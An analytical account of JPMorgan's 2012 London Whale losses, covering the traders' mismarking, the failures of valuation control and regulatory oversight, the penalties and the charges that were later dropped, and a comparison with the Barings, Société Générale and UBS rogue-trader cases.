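While the portfolio was making money, the CIO marked it at or very near the midpoint. The portfolio then lost money on each of the last nine working days of January 2012. Iksil later told the bank's Task Force that Martin-Artajo had called the market "irrational" around then and told him to estimate the values himself. On 31 January Iksil emailed Martin-Artajo about the IG9 contracts, writing that "we can show that we are not at mids but on realistic level".

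Iksil had a motive to blame his superior when he spoke to the Task Force, but the January email supports his account at least on the point that both men knew about the change.

The traders could have had honest doubts about the quotes, because most were indicative, few dealers were active, and a dealer who has guessed a customer's position may skew a quote against that customer. But in IG9 the CIO's own selling was holding the price down, so even the midpoint was probably too favourable to the CIO.

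The direction of the marks is also hard to explain as honest doubt about the quotes, because a trader who distrusts them should find some too favourable and others too harsh. According to Demos, an American think tank, the CIO's traders always picked the end of the range that reduced the measured losses. If an honest trader were equally likely to mark above or below the midpoint, the chance that ten independent marks would all favour the portfolio would be about 1 in 1,000.

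Because the positions were so large, small changes to the marks had a large effect on reported losses. On 12 March, ten-year protection on IG9 cost about 115 basis points. Grout moved the mark by two basis points, which reduced the reported loss by $90 million. Each basis point on that contract was therefore worth about $45 million, five times as much as in the invented example.

### Grout's spreadsheet

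From 12 to 16 March, Grout kept a spreadsheet that compared the losses he was reporting with the losses at midpoints. By 16 March the reported loss for the year was $161 million, while the loss at midpoints was $593 million. The traders had left out $432 million, nearly three quarters of the total.

On 15 March, at Iksil's request, Grout shared these figures with Martin-Artajo and confirmed that he was "not marking at mids", as they had discussed. The three men now had a precise figure for the gap between the reported marks and the midpoint, but the reports to New York continued to give only the smaller loss. A trader might want to know this gap even if he thought the reported marks were the best available estimates.

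Recorded telephone calls show that Iksil was uneasy about the mismarking. According to the Senate subcommittee, he told Grout that he could not keep this going. He thought Martin-Artajo expected them to correct the marks at the end of the month, and he did not know where Martin-Artajo wanted to stop. Zeissler and Metrick quote him calling the mismarking "idiotic" and the portfolio "more and more monstrous".

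Iksil was guessing at what his supervisor wanted, so the calls are weaker evidence against Martin-Artajo than a recorded order would be. They are good evidence that Iksil did not believe in the valuation, because he called it idiotic when speaking to a colleague before any investigation had started.

Someone who hides losses this way soon reaches a limit, because the understatement does not build up from one day to the next. Demos gives the example of a position acquired at 7 that now has a midpoint of 5. A trader who marks it at 6 shows a loss of 1 instead of 2. If the midpoint then falls to 4 and the trader marks the position at 5, that day's loss is 1 by either method, and the total is still understated by only 1. To hide the second day's loss as well, the trader would have to leave the mark at 6, further from the midpoint than before. A trader who keeps doing this eventually has a mark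 that no dealer's quote supports.

The March figures fit this pattern. The traders had reported losses of about $169 million by the end of February, and the total hardly changed in the first half of March. Over the next ten working days it jumped by $558 million, to $719 million. Measured at midpoints, the loss over those ten days was about $600 million, so the traders were by then reporting most of the new losses. The gap between the reported and midpoint totals grew only from $432 million to roughly $500 million. The traders may have reached the limits of the quotes or been preparing for the month-end check.

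Fortune's *Former London Whale boss* (2013) reported that the traders once recorded a daily loss of $12 million when the real loss was $600 million. The $600 million figure is very close to the total loss at midpoint prices from the start of 2012 to 16 March, so the article may have compared a single day's loss with an eleven-week total.

On 10 April the CIO first reported a loss of $6 million, then reissued the report with a loss of $400 million. At $45 million per basis point, hiding the $394 million difference in the ten-year IG9 contract alone would have required moving the mark by almost nine basis points, more than an ordinary difference of opinion about the midpoint would explain.

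### Why the bank's checks passed the marks

Regulators require banks to check the prices their traders put on derivatives. In the CIO, the Valuation Control Group tested these prices at the end of each month and could change them. The group reported to the chief financial officer of the CIO, the unit whose results it was checking. The traders' prices for 31 March understated the loss by about $500 million, but the group asked for an adjustment of only $17 million.

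The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described the group as "woefully ineffective and insufficiently independent" of the traders. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss* quotes the SEC as saying that spreadsheet miscalculations caused large valuation errors and that subjective methods made it easier for the traders to mismark positions.

Even a competent group can miss this kind of mismarking if it tests positions one at a time. Honest estimates differ, so a price-checker normally allows some distance from the midpoint. In another invented case, a book has 20 positions and the checker accepts any mark within $25 million of the midpoint value. A trader who marks each position $20 million too favourably passes all 20 tests and hides $400 million. The checker can catch this by adding up the differences, counting those that help the trader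 as positive and those that hurt as negative, because honest differences should largely cancel out.

Testing only at month-end is another weakness, because traders know when the test will happen. But here the month-end marks were wrong too, and the group passed nearly all of them.

On 30 March, the last working day of the quarter, the bank's internal auditors concluded that the Valuation Control Group needed improvement in several areas, which counted as an adverse rating. The bank therefore had a warning before the group tested the marks that would go into the first-quarter results.

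That rating and a series of disputes with other firms led senior managers to ask the bank's Controller, its head of accounting, for a special review. On 10 May the Controller concluded that the CIO's valuations were consistent with industry practice and that it had properly reported a first-quarter loss of $719 million. The loss would have been about $1.2 billion at midpoint prices. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the bank's outside auditor, agreed with the Controller's conclusions. JPMorgan filed its quarterly report the same day.

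A difference of nearly $500 million could be accepted because the rules do not require firms to use midpoint prices. If dealers quote 100 to 104, a firm may decide that 100 is the fairest estimate. The Controller accepted the marks as ones that a firm in the industry could reasonably have used, which was a defensible answer to that narrow question.

The question was too narrow for the circumstances. The CIO had marked at midpoints while it was making money and moved away from them in the month it began to lose, which cut the reported loss by about 40 per cent. A valuation method should not depend on whether the position is making money, so a reviewer who compared the March marks with those of the previous autumn had good reason to ask the traders why they had changed methods. The review took place after the portfolio had become front-page news, and the quarterly report was due soon, which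 left little time to investigate motives at length.

### Disputes with the other side

The other parties to the CIO's contracts could check its prices independently. Firms that trade default swaps value them regularly, and the side that has lost money posts collateral, usually cash or safe bonds. The collateral protects the other side if the firm that posted it fails. If the two firms value the contract differently, they disagree about how much collateral is due. In the invented example, the trader would acknowledge a loss of $90 million, while the buyer of the protection, marking at the midpoint, would ask for collateral against $108 million.

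In March and April, several firms disputed the CIO's figures. According to the Senate subcommittee, the disputed amounts peaked at $690 million. Some of these firms were also getting different values for the same instrument from JPMorgan's own investment bank, which traded the same kinds of contract and marked them at midpoints.

Collateral disputes are common in illiquid markets, and because each side has an interest in marking in its own favour, a dispute alone does not show which firm is wrong. But senior managers ordered the CIO to return to midpoint prices, and the disputes were over by the end of May. If the other firms had been skewing their own marks by a similar amount, moving the CIO to the midpoint would have removed only about half of the difference. The quick settlement therefore suggests that most of the error was in the CIO's marks.

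(The $690 million peak is close to the $660 million by which the bank later restated its results, but the two measure different things. The disputes covered only the contracts that other firms questioned, and the restatement covered the portfolio as it stood on 31 March.)

Unlike the Valuation Control Group, which checked the traders' prices, the outside firms had their own prices for the contracts, did not depend on the traders for information, and stood to lose money if they accepted a bad mark. The group would have gained little by challenging the traders over hundreds of millions of dollars, and would have had to defend its figures inside the unit that had produced the marks.

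### The restatement and the question of good faith

In June, the bank's Task Force found emails and recorded calls that "raised questions about the integrity of the marks", in words quoted by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. After consulting PricewaterhouseCoopers again, the bank decided it could no longer be confident that the 31 March marks were good-faith estimates. On 13 July it restated its first-quarter results, cutting revenue by $660 million, or 2.5 per cent, and net income by $459 million, or 8.5 per cent. The cut to net income was well above the 5 per cent of profit that accountants often use as a first rule of thumb for whether an error matters to investors.

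The bank changed its view of the 31 March marks because it had learned more about why the traders chose them, not because it had new information about market prices on that date. Fair value is an estimate, and accounting rules allow judgement as long as the estimate is sincere. In a range of 100 to 104, a trader may enter 100 if they believe it is the best estimate, but entering 100 to make the loss smaller while believing the right figure is 102 is misreporting.

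This kind of rule is hard to enforce using only the numbers. The Controller's review had accepted a pattern of marks that became indefensible once the traders' own words were known. If Iksil and Grout had discussed the marks only in person and Grout had not kept a spreadsheet, the $719 million figure might have stood. A bank can avoid this problem by requiring midpoints for every position and recording any allowance for exit costs separately, so that nobody has to work out what a trader believed.

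The restated loss of $1,379 million was also larger than the $1.2 billion calculated from the Controller's midpoints. The bank may have used different price sources in July, or allowed for the cost of selling such large positions.

### What the marks hid from the bank

The CIO's traders knowingly reported smaller losses than they had calculated, first to managers in New York and then, through the bank's accounts, to its shareholders. American prosecutors later charged Martin-Artajo and Grout over the marks. The traders' positions were on the bank's books, and they did not invent trades to cover their losses, as traders in some other scandals did.

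Drew told the Senate in March 2013, "I did not, and do not, believe that I engaged in any misconduct", as Fortune reported. She has said she first learned of Grout's spreadsheet after she left the bank. This is plausible, because Grout had sent it to Martin-Artajo in London, and the daily report she received gave only the losses at the traders' marks.

The false figures probably affected Ina Drew's decisions. In January she had refused to spend $516 million on shrinking the portfolio. By 16 March the portfolio had lost more than that when valued at midpoint prices, but the reports she saw showed a loss of only $161 million. With the correct figure, she might have stopped the trading a week or more before 23 March and prevented some of the month's largest trades.

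The mismarking explains much less about how the position arose. The CIO's managers approved the larger trades on 26 January, when the mismarking was only beginning and the CIO was already reporting losses on the portfolio almost every day. The $660 million restatement was only about a tenth of the eventual $6.2 billion loss. Accurate marks would have revealed losses on the existing positions sooner, but would not have made those positions any cheaper to close.

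## What managers and regulators knew, and who was held responsible

Between late January and April 2012, the traders' marks hid the true size of the losses from managers in New York. But the portfolio's growth, the limit breaches, the new VaR model and the $6.3 billion stress figure were all reported to people who could have stopped the trading, and some of this information also went to the bank's regulators.

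### Inside the CIO

Macris and Martin-Artajo, Iksil's superiors in London, knew more than anyone above them. They had Iksil's warnings from January, and from 15 March Martin-Artajo also had Grout's figures for the understated losses.

On 28 March, five days after Drew stopped the trading, Macris met supervisors from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that he had not been open about the portfolio's troubles at that meeting or in a telephone call on 10 April, the day the portfolio lost $415 million. The FCA did not accuse him of mismarking.

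Drew knew of several of the breaches, although staff in London misled her about the losses. Even without accurate marks, she could have asked how much protection the traders had bought and sold since the order to cut risk-weighted assets. Trade records, which nobody had falsified, showed that net notional was growing by an average of $35 billion a month.

Hogan and Goldman, two of the people best placed to challenge her, had started their jobs around January. The Senate subcommittee found that Goldman spent the next three months settling in and did not respond vigorously to the breaches.

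### Dimon, Braunstein and Hogan

A few weeks after Dimon and Braunstein ordered the RWA cut, Dimon and Hogan raised the bankwide VaR limit. Neither Dimon nor Hogan is known to have asked why a unit under orders to reduce risk needed room to take more. They had a partial excuse, because staff had told them that a better model would soon show the breach to be a measurement error.

The excuse was weaker by April, because when Dimon told analysts on 13 April that the press stories were a "complete tempest in a teapot", he knew that the portfolio had lost about $400 million on 10 April. Wilmot had also sent him the analysis showing that the portfolio would lose money if credit worsened. On the same call, Braunstein told analysts that regulators could see the positions fully and received regular information about them. The Senate subcommittee found that this was untrue.

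Dimon withdrew the remark in May. He had received bad advice before making it. According to the bank's Task Force, the London traders had forecast a second-quarter result between a loss of $150 million and a gain of $250 million. The actual loss was $4.4 billion. Still, the forecast came from the traders whose positions were in question, and the loss on 10 April alone was more than twice their worst case for the whole quarter.

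### The audit committee

A board's audit committee oversees a company's accounts on behalf of shareholders. In late April, JPMorgan's managers learned much that the committee needed to know before the bank filed its quarterly report on 10 May. The bank later admitted to the SEC that its managers had not kept the committee adequately informed.

Senior managers knew that the investment bank used much more conservative prices for the same kinds of derivatives, and that its prices would have added about $750 million to the CIO's first-quarter loss. They also knew that outside firms valued some of the positions at $500 million less than the CIO did. They were rewriting the CIO's valuation policies to fix the faults. Some executives were reluctant to sign the internal statements that support the chief executive's and chief financial officer's legal certification of the accounts.

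Adding $750 million to the traders' figure of $719 million gives a loss of $1,469 million, which is within $90 million of the $1,379 million the bank settled on in July. The bank already had this estimate in April, but it published one that was $660 million too low.

It was the committee's job to decide whether the Controller's review of the marks was good enough, but it lacked the facts that might have led it to disagree with the Controller. George Canellos, then co-director of the SEC's enforcement division, wrote in *Statement on SEC Enforcement Action Against JPMorgan* (2013) that the committee "was in the dark about the extent of these problems". The managers could reply that the Controller had found the marks acceptable and that the outside auditor agreed, but the committee still needed the missing facts to judge the review.

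Much less is known about what the directors responsible for risk policy heard during the first quarter. The board later called for more systematic reports to them, which suggests that they had not heard much.

### The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency

In December 2010, before the portfolio grew, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told the CIO to document its investment policies and decisions. According to the Senate subcommittee, Drew objected that senior management, including Dimon, already knew what the unit was doing and that the unit did not need more limits or reports. The OCC did not check whether the CIO had complied until after the losses.

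At a regular meeting at the end of January 2012, the CIO told the OCC that the portfolio would shrink that year, though the CIO's managers had approved the larger trades only days before. Whoever spoke for the CIO may have believed the statement, since the order to cut RWA was still in force and the new positions were supposed to help carry it out. But the statement gave the OCC less reason to check whether the portfolio was growing.

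The bank's routine reports to the OCC should have corrected that impression. They included the VaR breach in January and the new model, which had halved the CIO's reported VaR. The examiners should have called the bank about such a sudden drop just after a breach, but they did not.

The bank then left out information. The Senate subcommittee found that it did not send its usual monthly reports on the CIO for February and March, and that the OCC did not ask for them until April, after the press stories. The bank had also stopped sending daily results for its investment bank for a couple of weeks around the start of February. Dimon gave that order, according to an OCC examiner, because he thought the OCC was getting too much information. (Those reports covered a different unit, so they would not have revealed the CIO's losses.)

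The Senate subcommittee blamed both JPMorgan and the OCC, and the evidence supports that finding. JPMorgan withheld reports that the OCC was used to receiving. The OCC should have treated their absence as a warning, but overlooked it for two consecutive months. Comptroller Curry testified in March 2013 that the OCC's supervision had concentrated on the CIO's investment portfolio rather than its credit derivatives. That portfolio held about $350 billion of depositors' money, so the priority was understandable until the CIO began breaching its risk limits.

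### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve supervised JPMorgan as a group, mostly through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its staff noticed the risk in the CIO years before the loss. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, in *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), traced what happened to three proposed examinations.

| Year | Proposed examination of the CIO | Outcome |
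|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Review of its proprietary trading | Planned, never done |
| 2009 | Full examination, recommended by a team comparing market risk at several banks | Never done |
| 2010 | Examination of its governance, appetite for risk and risk management | Planned, never done |

The New York staff were short of time and people. During the financial crisis they had to set up new teams to supervise Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, while the JPMorgan team was dealing with the bank's takeover of Bear Stearns. JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals, so its supervisors found it hard to argue for more staff. The inspector general accepted these reasons for not doing the examinations but found no document explaining why the New York staff had left the 2009 recommendation out of their plans.

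The inspector general was more critical of the New York staff's failure to tell the OCC why they had wanted to examine the CIO, since a regulator too busy to examine a risk can still tell the other regulator about it. Relations between the two were poor. Interviewees described "turf battles", and several recalled that the OCC had refused to let New York examiners join one of its examinations of the CIO. Even so, New York staff told the inspector general that the OCC had covered the CIO's risks well enough.

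In 2011 the New York Fed replaced all but two members of its JPMorgan team, and the new team had about six weeks to take over. A senior OCC examiner estimated that a newcomer needed about 18 months to understand the bank, even when joining an experienced team. From November until February or March 2012, the new team spent much of its time on the Federal Reserve's annual review of banks' capital, which Drew had linked to the request for RWA cuts. During this period the CIO was tripling the portfolio, partly in an attempt to save capital. Federal Reserve staff learned how large the trades were from the newspapers on 6 April.

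Responsibility for supervision was also split between the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The CIO traded through the bank's London branch but ultimately booked the losing trades in an Edge Act corporation, a type of subsidiary that American banks use for foreign business. The Federal Reserve has primary responsibility for examining these corporations every year, but its New York staff were relying on the OCC to monitor the CIO.

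The inspector general would not predict that any of the three examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the loss. That caution is reasonable. An examination of risk management in 2010 should have discovered that the CIO already lacked any document linking the portfolio to the loans it was meant to hedge. But this discovery might have changed little, because the OCC asked the CIO for better documentation that same year and the CIO did not produce it.

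### The penalties on the bank

On 19 September 2013 JPMorgan settled with four authorities for about $920 million in total. It settled with a fifth, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the following month.

| Authority | Penalty | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | $300 million | Unsafe practices in the CIO's trading and its controls |
| FCA | £137.6 million (about $220 million) | Poor management and controls, and not being open with the regulator |
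| SEC | $200 million | Misstated first-quarter results, and an uninformed audit committee |
| Federal Reserve | $200 million | Poor oversight by the parent company |
| CFTC | $100 million | Reckless selling on 29 February 2012 |

JPMorgan admitted the facts in the SEC's order and acknowledged that it had broken securities law. Companies had usually settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings, so JPMorgan's admissions are stronger evidence than most settlements provide. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) cites the bank's failure to tell its board and the Federal Reserve about weaknesses that management had found.

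The CFTC's case concerned the trades themselves. By the end of February the CIO had sold protection on a net $65 billion of the ten-year IG9 contract, according to the CFTC (2013). The contract had almost six years left to run, so each basis point was worth roughly $35 million, and a fall of three basis points would have improved the marks by about $100 million. The traders talked of a need to "defend the position". On 29 February they sold nearly 11 times their average daily amount for the month, accounting for more than 90 per cent of the market's net volume that day. The price fell substantially over this period.

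The bank admitted that its traders had acted recklessly. Under older law, the CFTC would have had to prove that the traders intended to create an artificial price and succeeded, which is difficult when a seller can claim to have traded for other reasons. A law passed after the financial crisis let the CFTC charge reckless use of a "manipulative device" instead, and this was its first such case.

One of the agency's commissioners dissented. In *Statement of Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia Regarding JPMorgan's Use of Manipulative Device*, O'Malia (2013) wanted more time to investigate whether the bank had committed the more serious offence of price manipulation, and thought a court should rule on the untested charge. Because the bank settled, no court did, and it remains unresolved whether the traders meant to move the price or merely ignored the likelihood that they would.

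The five penalties total about $1.02 billion, or just under 5 per cent of JPMorgan's 2012 profit. Shareholders, whom the bank had misinformed, bore this cost as well as the trading loss. The SEC set aside its $200 million penalty for investors harmed by the inaccurate accounts, so some shareholders in effect compensated others. In 2015 the bank paid another $150 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

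### What happened to individuals

JPMorgan halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million. Drew resigned in May 2012 and voluntarily gave up about two years' pay. The bank parted with Macris, Martin-Artajo and Iksil and recovered about two years' pay from each.

In August 2013 American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout with offences including conspiracy and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a civil case against them. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *"London Whale" will testify against colleagues* that Iksil had agreed to testify, and prosecutors did not charge him. Martin-Artajo and Grout denied wrongdoing and stayed in Europe. A Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in 2015, and Grout was in France, which does not extradite its own citizens to the United States.

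The prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of things he had recently said and written about the case. The SEC dropped its civil case the following month, so no court has decided whether Martin-Artajo or Grout committed fraud. The evidence that the marks were too favourable doesn't depend on the prosecution, because it comes from the traders' recorded words, Grout's spreadsheet and the bank's own admissions, but it was never tested at trial.

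In Britain, the FCA dropped its action against Iksil in 2015. In February 2016 it fined Macris £792,900 for not being open with its predecessor.

Macris had meanwhile challenged the FCA over its 2013 notice fining the bank. The notice criticised "CIO London management" without naming anyone. Under British law, a regulator that identifies and criticises a third party in such a notice must normally let that person see it and respond. Macris argued that people in the industry would know the phrase meant him. Two lower courts agreed, but in March 2017 a majority of the UK Supreme Court ruled for the FCA. The majority held that a description identifies someone only if it works much like a name, either on its face or with the help of easily found public information, so it was not enough that colleagues could work out who was meant.

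The judgment was about procedure and did not decide whether the criticism of Macris was fair, but it affects how far the official record can be trusted. A bank negotiating a settlement wants the matter closed and has little reason to dispute how the document describes managers who have already left. After *Macris*, those managers often have no right to dispute the description themselves, however strong their reasons. The settlements are therefore good evidence of what JPMorgan was willing to admit about itself, but somewhat weaker evidence of how people who took no part in the negotiations behaved.

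### Three accounts of blame

JPMorgan's Task Force mostly blamed the CIO. It said the unit's managers and traders showed poor judgement, carried out a flawed strategy badly and failed to report their concerns to their superiors. It also faulted the bank for not strengthening the unit's controls as the trading became more complex. The Senate subcommittee said the bank disregarded its own limits, called speculation a hedge, and misled its regulators and investors. Iksil has said he was following instructions.

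The Task Force and the Senate subcommittee agree on most of the events and disagree mainly about how much of the responsibility lay outside the CIO. The Senate report places more of it there, and the evidence supports that view better. The Model Review Group approved the VaR model, the Controller accepted the marks, and Dimon and Hogan raised the limit. All of them were outside the CIO. Eight months after the Task Force reported, the bank also admitted to the SEC that its senior managers had failed to keep the audit committee informed.

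The Senate report is less convincing about intent. The bank clearly gave investors and the OCC a misleading picture in April 2012, but it is less clear that Dimon and Braunstein knew this when they spoke, given the forecasts they had received. They had enough bad news by then that they should have been more careful, so the evidence supports a charge of carelessness better than one of deceit.

Iksil gave his version in a letter to news organisations in February 2016, at about the time of the fine on Macris. He wrote that the losses "were not the actions of one person acting in an unauthorized manner". Fortune (2016) also reported his claim that he had repeatedly tried to warn the bank. Financial Advisor quoted him as saying that he was "instructed repeatedly" by managers to carry out the strategy, and that senior CIO managers had approved and monitored it.

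The documents support much of this, including the approval and the warnings. But Iksil also proposed the expansion, so he did more than carry out other people's ideas. And approval of the trading strategy does not excuse the marks. He may have been acting on Martin-Artajo's wishes with the marks too, but his calls to Grout suggest that he did not believe they were accurate.

In 2017 Iksil wrote on his website that senior executives had chosen him in late 2010 "to work as a screen for them", according to Finance Magnates' *JP Morgan's 'London Whale' Links CEO James Dimon to Trading Scandal*. He added that when the CIO had lost $1 billion, the bank as a whole had made $4 billion net of that loss.

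The second claim is less damaging than it sounds. If the CIO lost $1 billion on its contracts, the firms on the other side gained $1 billion between them. Another JPMorgan unit was among those firms, but it could not have made several billion dollars from that loss. The bank as a whole was earning about $5 billion a quarter, mostly from ordinary business, so a profit of $4 billion is no evidence that it gained from the CIO's mistakes. None of the emails and calls that investigators published shows executives planning in 2010 to use a trader as a "screen" for losses two years later.

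### Authorised, tolerated and hidden

When a manager approves a trade, others can later examine that decision. When a limit stays broken for three months, one person after another may have read the notice and done nothing, without anyone deciding to allow the breach. Concealment differs from both because managers never had the chance to object.

| Event | Status | Who approved it or knew |
|---|---|---|
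| Starting the credit derivatives business, 2006 | Authorised | CIO management |
| Expanding the trades, 26 January 2012 | Authorised | CIO management |
| Raising the bankwide VaR limit | Authorised | Dimon and Hogan |
| Adopting the new VaR model | Authorised | The Model Review Group |
| Continued breaches of CS01 and other limits | Tolerated | Drew, risk staff in the CIO and the wider bank, and the OCC |
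| Marks away from the midpoint, to hide losses | Hidden from New York | Iksil, Grout and Martin-Artajo |
| Extent of the valuation problems, before the May filing | Hidden from the audit committee | Senior management |

In January, the CIO's managers had approved a strategy of selling protection on investment-grade companies, so the sales of 29 February were of an authorised kind. But approving the strategy did not mean approving sales on that scale in one day, and the traders seem to have decided on the scale themselves.

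The growth of the portfolio is also hard to classify. The managers at the January meeting approved a type of trade without setting its size, and nobody there is known to have agreed to a net notional of $157 billion or any other ceiling. The CIO also had no concentration limit, so the traders could triple the portfolio without exceeding their instructions.

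## How the case differs from lone rogue traders

A rogue trader takes positions without the employer's authorisation and hides them. Three of the largest such losses led to official inquiries or court judgments, so their details are fairly reliable.

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore branch of Barings, a London merchant bank, that traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Barings authorised him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should carry little risk because each purchase has a matching sale. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, describes how he instead bet on Japanese share and bond prices for two and a half years and put the losses in secret accounts. He also ran the back office,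 which records and settles trades, so nobody independent checked his entries. In February 1995 the losses reached £827 million, more than twice the bank's capital, and Barings collapsed.

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at Société Générale in Paris, was supposed to offset any risky position within hours, and his whole desk could carry no more than €125 million of risk overnight. In January 2008 he held €50 billion of futures on European share indices, 400 times that limit and well above the bank's €31 billion of capital. He hid them by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction. The bank lost €4.9 billion, after subtracting a gain he had hidden the year before. These figures come from the Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for criminal and civil cases, which upheld his conviction and five-year sentence.

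Kweku Adoboli worked on UBS's exchange-traded funds desk in London. UBS let the desk hold up to $50 million of net risk overnight. Adoboli lost $2.3 billion, mostly on share-index futures, and disguised his positions by recording real trades late and inventing others, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) fining the bank. A jury convicted him of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting.

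| | Barings, 1995 | Société Générale, 2008 | UBS, 2011 | JPMorgan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the position | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The CIO's managers, without setting its size |
| What the traders hid, and how | Positions and losses, in secret accounts | Positions, gains and losses, with fictitious trades and forged emails | Positions and losses, with fictitious and late-recorded trades | Part of the losses, with favourable marks |
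| Who could see the size | London saw the requests for cash, but no true record of the trades | Managers could open the full trade records, but relied on net summaries | Staff who matched trades saw fragments | The CIO's managers and risk staff, from accurate trade records |
| What ended it | Losses larger than the bank's capital | Questions about fictitious trades | The bank's discovery of the trading, after weeks of unmatched entries | Drew's order to stop, then months of closing positions |
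| Control most likely to have stopped it | A back office independent of Leeson | Confirming every trade with the other side | Rejecting internal trades that had no matching entry | An enforced limit on size |

The last row is a judgement made with hindsight. UBS did compare its records and found trades that did not match, but junior staff accepted Adoboli's explanations.

### What a search for unauthorised trades would have found

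Every real trade involves another firm, so a bank can look for invented trades by having staff who are independent of the trader confirm each one with that firm. Staff can also compare records across the bank's systems and check that cash has moved as the trades require.

Kerviel hid his positions by recording fictitious trades that offset them. If a trader buys €50 billion of futures and records a fictitious sale of the same amount, the bank's report shows no net risk and the desk appears to be within its €125 million limit. When a checker finds that the sale had no buyer, the bank removes it from the records and the whole position is exposed.

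Société Générale caught Kerviel when staff questioned trades he had recorded with a firm called Baader and found that they did not exist. He had invented them to hide a profit of about €1.4 billion at the end of 2007, which he could not report without revealing how he had made it. The CIO's traders could report their gains openly because their managers already knew about the positions.

The same checks would have found nothing wrong with the CIO's positions. The traders had dealt with real firms that could confirm every trade, and the unit's managers had approved the strategy. An auditor could have correctly reported that nobody was trading without permission while the portfolio's net notional tripled. Outside firms disputed the CIO's valuations of the contracts that spring, but not that the contracts existed.

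Accurate records at Société Générale would have shown that Kerviel's position was 400 times his desk's limit. He told the investigating judge that the bank would probably have made him cut the position if he had not hidden it. At JPMorgan, accurate records would have shown a larger loss on the same position, which managers had let the traders build.

Confirming trades would have exposed Kerviel but not the CIO. A limit on gross size, which counts purchases and sales separately instead of netting them, could have revealed the size of both positions, provided someone enforced it. Kerviel's fictitious sales lowered his net position without lowering the amount he had bought, so they would not have brought him back under such a limit. Société Générale had no limit on the notional value of his trades, and the French banking regulator found that this broke its rules. The CIO had no concentration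 limits either.

### Whether Kerviel's superiors knew

The rogue traders' employers were not wholly innocent. Kerviel at first accepted that his bank knew nothing about his positions, but he later argued that his superiors must have known. On appeal in 2012, he claimed that the bank's whole hierarchy had plotted to blame him for its losses on American mortgages.

His claim of a plot is hard to believe, but he had stronger evidence that managers had missed or tolerated warnings. They let him make small bets of up to about 500 futures contracts if he closed them the same day, although this was outside his formal job. In late 2007 the exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice about his trades, and in the second letter it mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts within two hours. The appeal court in Paris accepted that a full reading of the letters should have alerted his manager. The manager had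 had two hours' training on the trading system and admitted that he did not know how to use it.

The bank's compliance staff had passed the exchange's questions to Kerviel, who replied with technical explanations and a forged list of positions. The court counted this against him, since he would have had no need to deceive people who already knew. It also noted that he had lost about €2.5 billion by mid-2007. A bank that knew this would hardly have let a junior trader go on to risk more than its entire capital.

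The judges also treated Kerviel's pay as evidence that his superiors did not know he was €1.4 billion in profit. At his review in late 2007, he asked for a bonus of €600,000 and was due to receive €300,000, which the court remarked would have been rather ungrateful if they had known about the profit.

These are good arguments against the claim that the bank knew everything. They have less force against the milder claim that managers preferred not to look too closely at a profitable trader, since such managers would not have known about the €1.4 billion either.

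The French courts eventually treated the bank's knowledge and its negligence as separate questions. In 2012 the Paris court found that the bank had failed to supervise Kerviel for more than a year, but still ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. It believed the law did not allow a victim's carelessness to reduce the damages for a deliberate offence against property. In 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction but set aside the award, holding that when several parties' faults contribute to a loss, judges must decide each party's share.

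A court in Versailles then reduced the damages to €1 million in September 2016, about one five-thousandth of the loss. Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank* reported the court's finding that the bank's "multiple faults" had played a "major and decisive role". According to a passage that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted, the judges attributed these faults to management choices that had put profit ahead of controlling risk. But they rejected the claim that the bank was behind the trades. *Affaire Kerviel* (Dufour, 2016), an article for a French legal daily, quotes them as saying that Kerviel could not explain why the bank would have wanted such insane risks, or why he had gone to such lengths to hide them.

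Kerviel did win once, in an employment tribunal, on whether Société Générale had known about his misconduct. French employers have two months to start disciplinary action after learning of misconduct. In June 2016 the tribunal found that the bank had acted too late, which implied that it had known earlier, and ordered it to pay him compensation. An appeal court reversed this in 2018, and the Cour de cassation (2021) upheld the reversal. It reasoned that his criminal conviction for breach of trust depended on the bank not having known, so an employment court could not find otherwise. The ruling settled the legal position but added no new evidence about what his managers knew.

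Societe Generale's *Kerviel case* (2016) acknowledges weaknesses in the bank's controls but attributes their failure to Kerviel's fraud. Both points are consistent with the judgments, though the Versailles court gave the bank's faults much more weight.

### What UBS and Barings could see

Adoboli's supervisors at UBS also saw some of what he was doing. The FSA found that his desk broke its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011, and that managers learned of each breach. After one, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit and reminded it to ask before exceeding the limit. After two others, nobody took any specific action. The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers did not ask why.

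In August, Adoboli asked the staff who checked his results to suspend or adjust $1.6 billion of profits and losses, and a junior employee agreed without much challenge. Adoboli blamed the bank's culture at his trial, according to HuffPost UK's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012). His supervisors' tolerance of breaches gives that defence some support, but the breaches were in records he had falsified, so the supervisors were not accepting the position he really held. The CIO's managers, by contrast, were told of breaches in a real portfolio.

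Leeson hid his losses at Barings in secret accounts, but he still needed cash to cover them because futures exchanges collect money from traders whose positions lose value. He had to ask London for it. Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's finance minister, told Parliament that the bank sent the money without checking the requests against any known trades (Hansard, 1995). Managers thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million as collateral. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up control of the back office, but management had not made the change.

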